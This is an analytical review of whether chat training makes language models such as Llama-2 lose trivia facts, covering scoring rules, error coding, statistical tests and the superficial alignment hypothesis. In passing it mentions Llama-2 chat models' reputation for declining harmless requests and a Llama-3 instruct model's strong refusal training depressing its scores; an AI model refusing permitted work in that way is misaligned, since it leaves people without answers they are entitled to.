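# Does chat training erase a language model's knowledge or change how it answers? Error analysis of base and chat models

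## Base models, chat models and five explanations for a lost answer

Developers of large language models usually make two versions of each. The base model has learned only to predict text. The chat model (also called the instruct or instruction-tuned model) is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it is the one most people use. The chat model often fails on plain factual questions that its base model answers correctly. For example, in *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked both 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2 which British artist's works include "The First Real Target". The base model correctly answered Peter Blake, but the chat model answered Patrick Caulfield, another British painter.

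The wrong name alone doesn't show whether the chat model forgot the right one. Thakur and colleagues suspected that chat training had made the model "unlearn" some facts, and the link between the work and Blake may be gone from the network. But the link may also still be there, with some other change making the model give a different name. The base version of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, answered David Hockney and its chat version answered Damien Hirst, so base models make this kind of mistake even without chat training.

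### From predicting text to answering people

Pretraining adjusts a network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Storing something about Peter Blake helps the network predict text about him, so it picks up facts during pretraining, but nobody keeps a list of which ones.

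A base model may not answer a question presented on its own. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes base models that repeat the question, invent further questions or drift into background material, as one would expect of a system that continues text. The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples first and leaves its parameters unchanged. Thakur and colleagues put five trivia questions with short answers before each new question, all in the same "Q:" and "A:" pattern, which makes another short answer the most likely continuation.

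Post-training means all the training after pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the two stages that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on prompts paired with answers that people had written as demonstrations. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people ranked several of the model's outputs, and training pushed the model towards outputs that people would rank highly. Both stages change the parameters that hold the model's facts, so post-training could in principle damage a fact that none of its examples mention. The paper reported gains in truthfulness and only minimal losses on public benchmarks, so this early evidence did not point to heavy damage.

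Chat models are also trained to respond to prompts in a chat template, which Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes as a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. This format is rather different from a series of "Q:" and "A:" lines. For the chat models, Thakur and colleagues kept the five examples and added instructions to be concise and to answer in a few words, but the prompt they print has no turn markers. The two Llama-2 versions therefore differed in both their training and their prompts.

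### Questions from memory, and how to score them

The Blake question is an example of closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer from its parameters, without documents or search. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave the task that name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with a student taking an exam without notes.

The question comes from TriviaQA, a set of about 95,000 question-answer pairs that Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They built it as a reading test with documents attached, but closed-book studies leave the documents out. When they examined 200 of the questions, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and more than half of those titles were people or places. Since so many answers are names, a model without the right name can still give another of the same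 type. Quiz questions also tend to contain several clues, so a model can sometimes reach the answer using only one of them.

PopQA is more uniform, with one question template for each of 16 relations. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built its 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They measured how well known each subject is by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly overall, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues also found that some relations are easy to guess. For example, models often answer "red" when asked for the colour of something. A right answer from a base model therefore doesn't prove that it had stored the fact, and some of the answers that seem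 to be lost in the chat model will have been lucky guesses by the base model.

Scoring also requires a rule for what counts as a correct answer. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals a reference answer, usually after a program has standardized capitalization and punctuation. It rejects "April 15th" if the reference is "April 15". TriviaQA reduces this problem by accepting Wikipedia's alternative names, so the references for the Blake question include "Sir Peter Blake" (and, by mistake, "Peter Balke"). The "contains" rule accepts any response that includes a reference answer, so a chat model can reply in a full sentence. Both rules can still reject a correct name in an unexpected form. One model that Roberts and colleagues tested gave "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for the actress Kate Mulgrew, which would fail under either rule. The "contains" rule can also accept a wrong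 answer, such as a response that mentions Blake only to rule him out.

Human graders avoid most of this. Thakur and colleagues told theirs to mark as a teacher would, accepting wordy answers and extra detail that is true, but rejecting "December" where the answer is "December 20". Individual graders agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. A cheaper method is to use a language model as the judge, which reads the question, the reference answers and the response, then marks the response right or wrong. On answers from the smallest Llama-2 base model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the wrong entities (answers of the right type that name the wrong person, place or thing), but only 33.9% of the answers that were too vague. A strong judge is therefore nearly as good as a person at catching an error like Caulfield.

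The choice of rule can swamp everything else. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded answers to 301 questions that real people had typed into a search engine, with these results for one version of InstructGPT:

| Prompt | Exact match | Human grading | InstructGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
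| 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |

Adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled the exact-match score but raised the human-graded score by about four points, so most of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers. The model judge wrongly ranked the prompt without examples above the prompt with them. Without examples, InstructGPT wrote long answers with invented details. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers of this kind, and the judge accepted 30 of them, while GPT-4 in the same role accepted 9.

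### Five explanations

A flip is a question that only one of the two models, base or chat, answers correctly. When the base model is right and the chat model is wrong, there are at least five possible explanations.

The least interesting explanation is a scoring artefact, where the chat model answers correctly but the scoring rule marks it wrong. This doesn't explain Caulfield, which is a real error. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that the automatic score had counted as errors. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them. The remaining 93, or 62%, were real errors.

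In a format failure, the model misses the answer because it responds in the wrong form. A chat model might write a paragraph on British pop art that never gives a name, or comment on the five examples instead of following their pattern. Thakur and colleagues considered a version of this explanation, in which chat models understand the question-and-answer pattern less well because it suits base models better. The explanation doesn't fit the Caulfield case well, because the chat model gave only a name, as requested.

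A changed answering policy is a shift in when the model guesses, hedges or declines, with its knowledge unchanged. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) left the instruct version of Llama-3 8B out of an experiment on recent news because it did poorly, which they attributed to its strong training to refuse. A refusal scores as an error even if the model could have produced the answer. The Caulfield case again looks different because the chat model gave a name. If Blake had still been its best candidate, a greater willingness to guess would have produced Blake.

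In an access failure, the fact is still in the model's parameters, but the given prompt does not elicit it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in something like its original context. In erasure, the stored fact itself is lost, so no prompt can bring it back. Changing the prompt or the post-training may be enough to recover an inaccessible fact, but the model has to be taught an erased fact again.

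Access failure and erasure can both produce a wrong entity. Whether the network has lost the answer "Blake" or merely can't retrieve it, it still has to produce a next token, and everything in the prompt points to the name of a British artist, such as Caulfield. Even an accurate count of wrong entities therefore can't distinguish access failure from erasure.

Testing the same question in other ways can help. In the table below, "brief retraining" means a short round of fine-tuning on other questions, using data that excludes the lost fact.

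| Explanation | Human grading | A better prompt | Multiple choice | Repeated sampling | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | The answer turns out to be right | May shorten the answer so that it scores | Right | Mostly right, once a person grades the samples | Raises exact match, leaves the human score alone |
| Format failure | Still wrong, or no answer to grade | The right answer returns | Right, if the model keeps to the options | Right whenever the form happens to work | Returns after a few examples of the format |
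| Changed answering policy | Mostly refusals and hedges, or more guesses than before | Returns when the prompt asks for a best guess | Right, if the model agrees to choose | Refusals mixed with right answers | Returns after examples that always answer |
| Access failure | Wrong, often a wrong entity | Returns under some wordings or with more context | Often right | The right answer turns up in some samples | May return, though nobody taught the fact |
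| Erasure | Wrong, often a wrong entity | Wrong under every prompt | No better than an informed guess | The right answer is no commoner than a guess | Stays wrong |

These are tendencies that follow from the definitions, and the results in every column can mislead. With four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, and a model that retains only the fact that the artist was a pop artist can do better by elimination. A single answer is only one draw from the model's probabilities, so Calderon and colleagues drew eight per question, but a model that cycles through British painters will sometimes name Blake by chance. Scores after retraining can mislead too. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on multi-step questions that contained no recent news, then asked about 100 events from after the end of its pretraining data. The base model scored 8% and the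 fine-tuned model 32%, although their training data should have contained almost nothing about these events, so some of what looks like recovery may be better guessing.

The tests can also disprove erasure but not prove it. If the model gives the right answer again, at well above the rate of guessing and without anyone supplying it, the fact was not erased. If it doesn't, the researcher may not have found the right prompt. Erasure is defined as the failure of every prompt, so failed attempts can only make it more believable.

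A flip can also have more than one cause. When asked who first scored 10,000 runs in Test cricket, Mistral's chat model replied in a full sentence that it was Sachin Tendulkar. The correct answer is Sunil Gavaskar, but exact match would have rejected the sentence even if it had named him, so the reply has the wrong form as well as the wrong entity. Access and policy can also combine, if a fact becomes harder to retrieve and the model's policy then determines whether it refuses or guesses. We should expect a mixture of causes across a few hundred questions.

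Thakur and colleagues use "unlearning" for knowledge that disappears as a side effect of alignment training, their term for the training that makes a chat model. In Llama-2's case, for example, nobody set out to remove knowledge of Peter Blake. Machine unlearning is a separate field, in which researchers deliberately try to remove particular data or knowledge, such as private records, from a trained model.

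### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, implies that erasure should be rare. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without RLHF, and had crowd workers compare its responses to 300 test prompts with those of commercial models. The workers rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. A thousand examples can't have taught the model much, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining.

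This argument is fairly persuasive about what post-training adds, but weaker about what it takes away. Training that adds almost nothing could still do some damage, and crowd workers comparing two pleasant responses are poor at noticing when one lacks a fact, such as a painter's name.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence, partly in Llama-2 itself. They had the chat model write a response to a question. For each token in the response, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings.

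That is good evidence that the two versions mostly agree, but an average over all tokens can hide lost answers, because each is only one or two tokens in a long response. The base model also predicts each token from what the chat model has already written. If the chat model has written "Patrick" in response to a question about a British artist, a base model would very probably continue with "Caulfield" as well, and the analysis would count this as agreement.

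Later tests have limited the hypothesis but not refuted it. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the remaining mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They also showed that the model a judge prefers is not always the more accurate one. After training on the LIMA examples, Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, against 46.5% after training on as many maths examples, yet GPT-4o as judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses 84.4% of the time. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, likewise objected that the earlier studies show only that superficial methods can achieve some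 degree of alignment, not how much of alignment is superficial.

Part of the quarrel was over words, since the original hypothesis came without a precise definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply a definition. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with access to the model:

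C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may be a prompt, a small set of training examples or a small change to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that, given the pretrained model, a short program is enough for good performance on many hard tasks. On the same kind of school maths, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B from below 30% to 72.2%. Post-training made good performance even easier to reach, perhaps partly because the post-training data included the training sets for the maths and instruction tests.

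The experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following. The measure would not work as well for a single fact, because the shortest program that gets the right answer out of any model is one that contains the answer. "Peter Blake" is only eleven characters, or 88 bits. A short program therefore doesn't prove that the model supplied the answer, which a test for a lost fact has to show.

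Laubrock's experiments come closer to separating what a model stores from what it answers. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) to make the same judgement. The probes separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average, lowering d′, a standard measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart, by 0.34. When the task was to judge whether negated statements are true, several base models answered badly even though probes could read the truth from their internal states, and post-training repaired the answers. In both cases, post-training mostly changed how the models turned their internal information into an answer, which fits the access-failure explanation. But Laubrock chose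 authorship partly because a model can judge it from the text alone, without retrieving facts from memory, and retrieval is the step in doubt when a chat model answers Caulfield.

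## Hand-coded errors of Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat on trivia questions

The claim that chat training made Llama-2 "unlearn" facts comes from an appendix to a paper by Thakur and colleagues on how well language models grade other models' answers. They gave the same trivia questions to nine "exam-taker" models, had people mark the answers, and compared the marks of thirteen "judge" models with the human ones. Eight of the exam-takers formed four pairs of base and chat models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. The ninth was GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model with no public base version. They also used the human marks to compare the two models in each pair.

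Thakur and colleagues chose the questions, prompts and error labels to test judges, which doesn't require separating forgetting from other causes of a wrong answer. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions unlearning. They first posted the paper in June 2024 and had revised it three times by that November. By the time they published it at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025, they had added judge models, changed their measure of agreement and hand-checked a second batch of answers. The numbers for base and chat models, and the conclusion they drew from them, stayed the same.

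### The exam

Every model answered the same 400 questions, randomly sampled from TriviaQA's validation set. The five solved questions in each prompt came from the training set. They asked for the actress who links two British television series (Pam Ferris), the meaning of "neologism" ("Word/expression"), a snooker champion (Neil Robertson), the Nazi leader who flew to Scotland in 1941 ("Hess") and the location of Narita airport ("Tokyo, Japan"). For base models, the prompt contained only these examples and the new question. Prompts for chat models also opened with a sentence telling the model that it was part of a question-answering benchmark and should look at the examples, which were followed by instructions to be brief.

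The description omits two settings. One is the decoding method, which turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model that would name Peter Blake six times in ten has a four-in-ten chance of being marked wrong. Sampling would add noise to both models in a pair, so it couldn't easily produce a lopsided result over 400 questions, but it would make any single flip much less informative.

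The other missing setting is the chat template. The printed prompt has no turn markers, but Thakur and colleagues don't state whether their software added them. The chat models therefore received either one user message containing all five examples or bare text of a kind that their post-training had largely moved them away from. Both formats are slightly odd for a chat model.

The exam-taker prompt may also have slightly favoured base models, or the smallest Llama-2, because it was tuned using answers from Llama-2 7B. Thakur and colleagues explain in their limitations section that human marking was expensive, so they had people mark only this model's answers while they repeatedly revised the prompt, the examples and the marking guidelines. The early version of the paper identifies the 600 answers they used to check agreement as the base model's.

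The Mistral pair has a different problem, because its chat model wasn't trained from its base model. According to the list of model versions, the base model was version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and the chat model was version 0.2 of the instruct model, which Mistral fine-tuned from a later base model. The two are closely related, but only the three Llama-2 pairs compare the same network before and after chat training.

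### How much of the gap survives human marking

One person marked each answer. Markers who weren't sure could write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", which sent the answer to further review. To justify using a single marker, Thakur and colleagues first had three people mark the same 600 answers from Llama-2 7B, and later another 600 from Llama-3.1 70B. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

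π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if both marked answers "correct" and "incorrect" at the same overall rates. For a model that gets 62.5% of its answers right, p_e is 0.625² + 0.375², or about 53%, so raw agreement overstates how reliable the marks are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, π was 96.4 for the first batch and 95.8 for the second, so the human marks are highly reliable.

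The table gives the score of each base model, then of its chat model, and in brackets the gap between them in percentage points.

| Pair | Exact match | "Contains" | Human marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.75 → 24.00 (22.75) | 50.75 → 39.00 (11.75) | 62.25 → 56.00 (6.25) |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.00 → 0.25 (55.75) | 60.00 → 46.25 (13.75) | 72.75 → 56.50 (16.25) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.75 → 36.25 (27.50) | 68.00 → 59.50 (8.50) | 83.75 → 72.25 (11.50) |
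| Mistral 7B | 59.50 → 20.25 (39.25) | 57.25 → 44.00 (13.25) | 71.75 → 60.75 (11.00) |

Exact match makes chat training look far more damaging than it is. It marked only one of Llama-2 13B chat's 400 answers correct, while people accepted 226. The rule therefore rejected at least 225 correct answers, presumably because the model wrapped nearly everything it wrote in extra words. Across the table, human marking removes 71% to 73% of the exact-match gap between base and chat models for the two smaller Llama-2 pairs and for Mistral, and 58% of it for Llama-2 70B. Most of the apparent loss is thus a scoring artefact, and comparing base and chat models by exact match mostly measures how tersely they write.

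But a gap remains in all four pairs, and wordiness can't account for it, because the human markers were told to ignore it. Two strong judge models agree with the human markers. For the 70B pair, GPT-4 Turbo's marks give a gap of 9.5 points and Llama-3 70B's give 10.75. The "contains" rule gives a smaller gap for this pair than human marking does because it rejects many correct answers in an unexpected form, which lowered the base model's score by 15.75 points and the chat model's by 12.75. The smaller gap is therefore not a sign that the human markers were hard on the chat model.

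Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. An answer that equals a reference also contains it, so no model should score higher by exact match than by "contains", yet Mistral's base model scores 59.5% by exact match and 57.25% by "contains". Perhaps the two programs cleaned up the text differently. The human-marked score for Llama-2 7B base is 62.25% in one table and 62.5% in another, and the score GPT-4 Turbo gave Llama-2 13B base is 75% in one and 71.5% in the other. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the gap in the human-marked scores, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure from the appendix.

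By human marking, Llama-2 13B base beats 7B base by about ten points, as one would expect from a larger model. The chat versions score 56.5% and 56.0%. If the gap between base and chat scores measures forgetting, chat training erased nearly all of the 13B model's advantage over the 7B, yet did less damage to the 70B model. That's possible, but it would be a strange pattern.

Trouble with the prompt explains it more naturally. The 13B chat model is also the one that strayed furthest from the short answers in the examples. One way to measure the straying is to subtract each chat model's exact-match score from its human-marked score, which leaves the correct answers that came in the wrong form:

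| Chat model | Correct but in the wrong form | Human-marked gap to its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.0 points | 6.25 points |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 40.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.25 points | 16.25 points |

The models that followed the examples less closely also lost more answers. This is what we'd expect if a poorly suited prompt had made the chat models lose some correct answers, but four data points prove very little, and heavier post-training could cause both the wordiness and the forgetting. Thakur and colleagues examined the errors of only the 70B pair and didn't look for this relationship. The prompt didn't prevent GPT-4 Turbo, also a chat model, from scoring 91.5% by human marking, the highest of the nine models. Its base model wasn't tested, so we don't know what it would have scored before post-training.

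### Fifty-six answers lost and ten gained

Thakur and colleagues published a pie chart showing how often the base and chat versions of Llama-2 70B were both right, both wrong, or only one was right. The table below reconstructs the number of questions in each group from those percentages, in whole questions.

| | Chat model right | Chat model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 279 | 56 | 335 |
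| Base model wrong | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 289 | 111 | 400 |

In the chart, the 14% slice (56 questions) must be the questions that only the base model answered correctly, and the 13.75% slice (55 questions) those that both models missed, although the text implies the reverse. The base model answered 335 questions correctly (83.75%), which is the 279 that both models answered correctly plus 56.

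McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two models on the same questions. It ignores the 334 questions on which they did equally well and looks only at the 66 flips. If the change from base to chat made no difference to accuracy, the flips should divide roughly 33 to 33. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (56 − 10)² / 66 ≈ 32

Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 one time in twenty, and above 32 less than one time in ten million. The same counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 15 points for the true gap. Marking errors can't explain the whole gap either. The markers disagreed with the majority verdict on about 1.5% of answers, or six in 400. Even if six of the base model's wrong answers had been marked right and six of the chat model's right answers had been marked wrong, the net loss would still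 be 34 questions, down from 46.

So the difference is real, but the test doesn't show what caused it. It can't separate the effect of chat training from that of the extra instructions in the prompt, because all 66 flips involve both.

The chat model missed 56 of the 335 questions that the base model got right (17%), but it also correctly answered 10 of the 65 that the base model got wrong (15%). Erasure can't explain those ten gains. Chat training could conceivably have taught the model a few of the ten facts, but more likely the base model had some trace of the answer and happened to miss, or the chat model got lucky. Either way, a fair number of the questions must be close calls, where a small change in the model or the prompt can change whether the answer is right. Such changes should produce losses as well as gains. If all ten gains are close calls, then about ten of the 56 losses probably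 are too, which leaves about 46 that need another explanation.

### The error codes

Thakur and colleagues sorted the 70B pair's wrong answers by hand, using error codes they had developed to see which kinds of mistake a judge model misses. They had first applied the codes to 900 answers from Llama-2 7B base. They illustrate the codes with a question about the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The correct answer is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I.

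| Code | Example of a wrong answer | Share in Llama-2 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entity | Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | 86.9% |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | 37.3% |
| Too few entities | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 2.47% |
| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | 2.7% |
| Other | An apology for not knowing the answer | 1.23% |

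The shares add up to 130.6%. Perhaps one answer could receive several codes. The examples suggest this, because James I was a Stuart, so the answers that illustrate "too few" and "too many" each also contain a wrong entity. Or perhaps 37.3% is a misprint for 7.3%, which would bring the total to 100.6%. Thakur and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. They report high agreement between markers on whether an answer is right or wrong, but don't report agreement on the codes, which may be lower because the categories overlap.

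For most trivia questions the overlap hardly matters, because the answer is a single name. A more important limitation is that the codes sort answers by how they compare with the reference, which suits a study of what makes a judge grade answers wrongly but doesn't separate the causes of an error. "Incorrect entity" applies whether the model never learned the fact, learned it and lost it, or still has it but produced something else.

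The published bar chart for the 70B pair uses six codes, the sixth being "no answer". The base model has 77 wrong entities and the chat model has 108. Each model has 16 under-specified answers. The counts for the other four codes are all below 10 and total 16 across the two models.

These counts don't fit the human marks. The base model got only 65 questions wrong, so it can't have named a wrong entity on 77, even if an answer can carry several codes. The chart may come from an earlier round of marking or a different run of the models. The mismatch doesn't overturn the finding that the chat model names more wrong entities. If the base model's total of 65 errors and the chat model's count of 108 wrong entities are both right, the true difference is at least 43, which is more than the chart shows. However, the most important figure in the argument is uncertain by a dozen answers or more.

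### Three examples of "unlearning"

Thakur and colleagues print three questions as examples of unlearned knowledge, each with the answers of Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B.

| Question | Correct answer | Llama-2 70B, base → chat | Mistral 7B, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which British artist's works include "The First Real Target"? | Peter Blake | Peter Blake → Patrick Caulfield | David Hockney → Damien Hirst |
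| Who first scored 10,000 runs in Test cricket? | Sunil Gavaskar | Sunil Gavaskar → Sachin Tendulkar | Sachin Tendulkar → Sachin Tendulkar |
| Which jacket maker, based in Simonside near Newcastle, began with "Uncle Harry's Coat"? | Barbour | Barbour → Barbour | Barbour → Jack Walker & Sons |

These examples give six comparisons of a base model with a chat model, and only three show a lost answer. Llama-2 70B loses the answers to the Blake and Gavaskar questions. Mistral's base model already got both wrong, so its chat model had no correct answer to lose. On the third question, only Mistral loses the answer, but the Mistral models aren't a true pair and no one coded their errors. Llama-2 70B chat answers that question correctly, which is slight evidence against unlearning in Llama-2 70B.

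On the cricket question, Llama-2 70B chat gave the same wrong answer, Tendulkar, as Mistral's base model, which had no chat training. Tendulkar scored more Test runs than anyone else, so his name is associated with Test runs in general, while the fact about Gavaskar is specific. A model that has learned the specific fact only weakly seems to give the more famous name instead. Chat training could cause this error by damaging the stored link to Gavaskar, or by making "Tendulkar" slightly more probable while leaving the link intact. For example, if the base model had given Gavaskar a probability of 45% and Tendulkar 40%, a very small shift would change the answer without erasing the fact. The probabilities would settle which explanation is right, but Thakur and colleagues print only the answers.

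### From wrong names to "unlearning"

The argument for unlearning has five steps:

1. The gap survives human marking, so wordiness isn't the whole cause.
2. What remains is due either to the chat models' worse understanding of a prompt format that suits base models, or to knowledge that they unlearned in alignment training.
3. A model that misunderstood the prompt would give answers that can't be parsed or are entirely off the mark.
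4. The chat model gives no more answers like that than the base model does, but it names the wrong entity substantially more often.
5. Therefore the gap is due to unlearning, "at least to some extent".

The human-marked scores support the start of the argument. The prompt hypothesis was also sensible to test. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, in the RLHF Book, describes few-shot prompting as the way to test base models, so a prompt with five solved examples and a sixth question suits a base model better than a chat model.

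That test of the hypothesis is too crude, though, because it catches only a prompt that fits a model so badly that its answers become incoherent. A prompt can also fit less badly, so that the model still names an artist but is less likely to name the right one. The wording of a prompt can change how many facts a model gets right even when its parameters stay fixed. When Kamalloo and colleagues added examples to InstructGPT's prompt, its human-graded score rose by about four points. A mild mismatch would produce tidy, plausible but wrong names, which is what Thakur and colleagues found and took as evidence against the prompt hypothesis.

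This could plausibly happen. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz websites, and a language model may well have seen some of them with their answers in pretraining. The base model's prompt, a plain list of questions and answers, looks a lot like a page from such a site. The chat model's prompt has the same questions and answers, but adds instructions before the examples and again just before the question being tested. If part of the base model's recall depends on the page-like format, adding instructions could weaken it. This is a guess that nobody has tested on these 400 questions, but the coding of errors can't rule it out.

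The rise in wrong entities is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most errors on trivia questions are wrong entities, whichever model makes them, and in the bar chart they account for about three-quarters of the base model's errors. The base model made about 100 errors in total and the chat model a little over 130. If the chat model's errors had followed the base model's mix, it would have named about 100 wrong entities. It named 108, and a difference of eight or so could easily be chance. Its under-specified answers would have gone up from 16 to about 21. They stayed at 16, which isn't surprising when the expected count is 21. The "stark difference" that Thakur and colleagues describe mostly reflects the chat model's larger total number of errors.

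The hand-coding does exclude some explanations for most of the 46-question loss, because not every cause would increase all types of error in proportion. If the chat model had merely become vaguer, the extra errors would be under-specified answers, and if it had become more cautious, they would be refusals. The chart shows almost no refusals for either model, which is informative because Llama-2's chat models have a reputation for declining harmless requests. In most of the extra errors, the chat model gave a specific but wrong name in a recognizable form, so it got worse at producing the right name under the prompt it was given.

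The second step fails because it includes only two explanations for the wrong names, unlearning and the prompt hypothesis. It omits access failure, in which the model retains the fact but can't retrieve it, and which predicts the same wrong names as unlearning. Even a perfect refutation of the prompt hypothesis therefore wouldn't establish whether the fact was lost or just unreachable.

"Unlearned" may have been a loose word for any drop in recall, and the quotation marks around it suggest some caution. In that sense the conclusion is close to correct, but it restates the gap more than it explains it. If the word means that facts have gone from the network, the exam results aren't enough to support it. Thakur and colleagues tested the base model only with the bare prompt and the chat model only with the instructions. If the chat model had also answered with the bare prompt and recovered half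 of the 56 lost questions, those 28 facts could not have been erased. If it had recovered none, erasure would look more likely, though a better prompt might still bring some of them back. They worked only with the answers they already had and never put the 56 questions to the chat model again.

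## Labelled errors after fine-tuning on medical questions

In August 2026, researchers examined the questions that a newer Llama model stopped answering correctly after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and then tested it on general trivia. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on general multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

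The researchers concluded that most of the missing facts were still in the model, and called the problem "factual access failure". When they labelled 300 of the lost answers, most had the wrong form and relatively few named the wrong entity. Thakur and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in Llama-2, but most of the disagreement is probably because the two studies chose the answers to label in different ways.

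### Choosing the answer and producing it

The general multiple-choice test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects. The tuned model did about as well on it as the original in both medical and non-medical subjects. This shows little about trivia, because MMLU and TriviaQA cover different knowledge, and a model could still answer school chemistry questions after losing facts about British painters.

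The researchers therefore tested the same facts in both forms. When the model had to write the answer itself, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. But it could still pick the right answer from a list of options, and it still ranked the right answer highly when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the candidates. If fine-tuning had erased a fifth of the facts, accuracy on the options should have dropped too, so this result is hard to reconcile with widespread erasure.

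But this doesn't show that the facts survived undamaged. A model may still pick the right answer from four options when its knowledge of a fact has weakened. The medical training also gave the model a lot of practice at multiple choice, which could hide a small loss of knowledge on one side of the comparison but wouldn't help on the other.

The researchers ran the same training on two other models, and the results were less clear. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's TriviaQA score fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, but it kept its general multiple-choice scores, which would be unlikely if it had really forgotten nearly all its trivia. The drop is almost certainly a breakdown in the form of its answers, like Llama-2 13B chat's score of 0.25% under exact match. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 64.8 to 49.0 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The version they used measures how much probability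 a model gives to true answers among a set of candidates, so this model did get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the rule that recognition survives has exceptions. Both Qwen models had also been through post-training before the medical questions, so Llama-3.1-8B is the only true base model of the three.

The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Switching off the added parameters restores the original model exactly, including its knowledge of trivia, so the medical training can't have literally overwritten any facts. It could still have amounted to erasure if the added parameters, while switched on, suppressed a fact under every prompt.

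### Three hundred lost answers

The original Llama answered all 300 labelled questions correctly and the tuned version got them all wrong, as scored by exact match. Of these errors, 232 (77.3%) were labelled as problems of format or verbosity. The other 68 were labelled as wrong entities, scoring artefacts or refusals.

In a typical format failure, the tuned model gave the right answer and then added an unrequested explanation. Exact match counts such an answer as wrong, but most people would call it correct. The scheme therefore does not clearly separate "format failure" from "scoring artefact", and a good part of the 77.3% may be answers that a teacher would have accepted.

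A program appears to have assigned the labels, which makes them consistent and cheap to produce, but it needs a rule for answers with more than one fault. Suppose the tuned model had answered the question about "The First Real Target" with "Patrick Caulfield, a British painter associated with pop art, who studied at...". This answer is too long and names the wrong artist. If the rule checks length first, the answer is counted only as verbose, and the true share of wrong entities could be higher than the labelled share.

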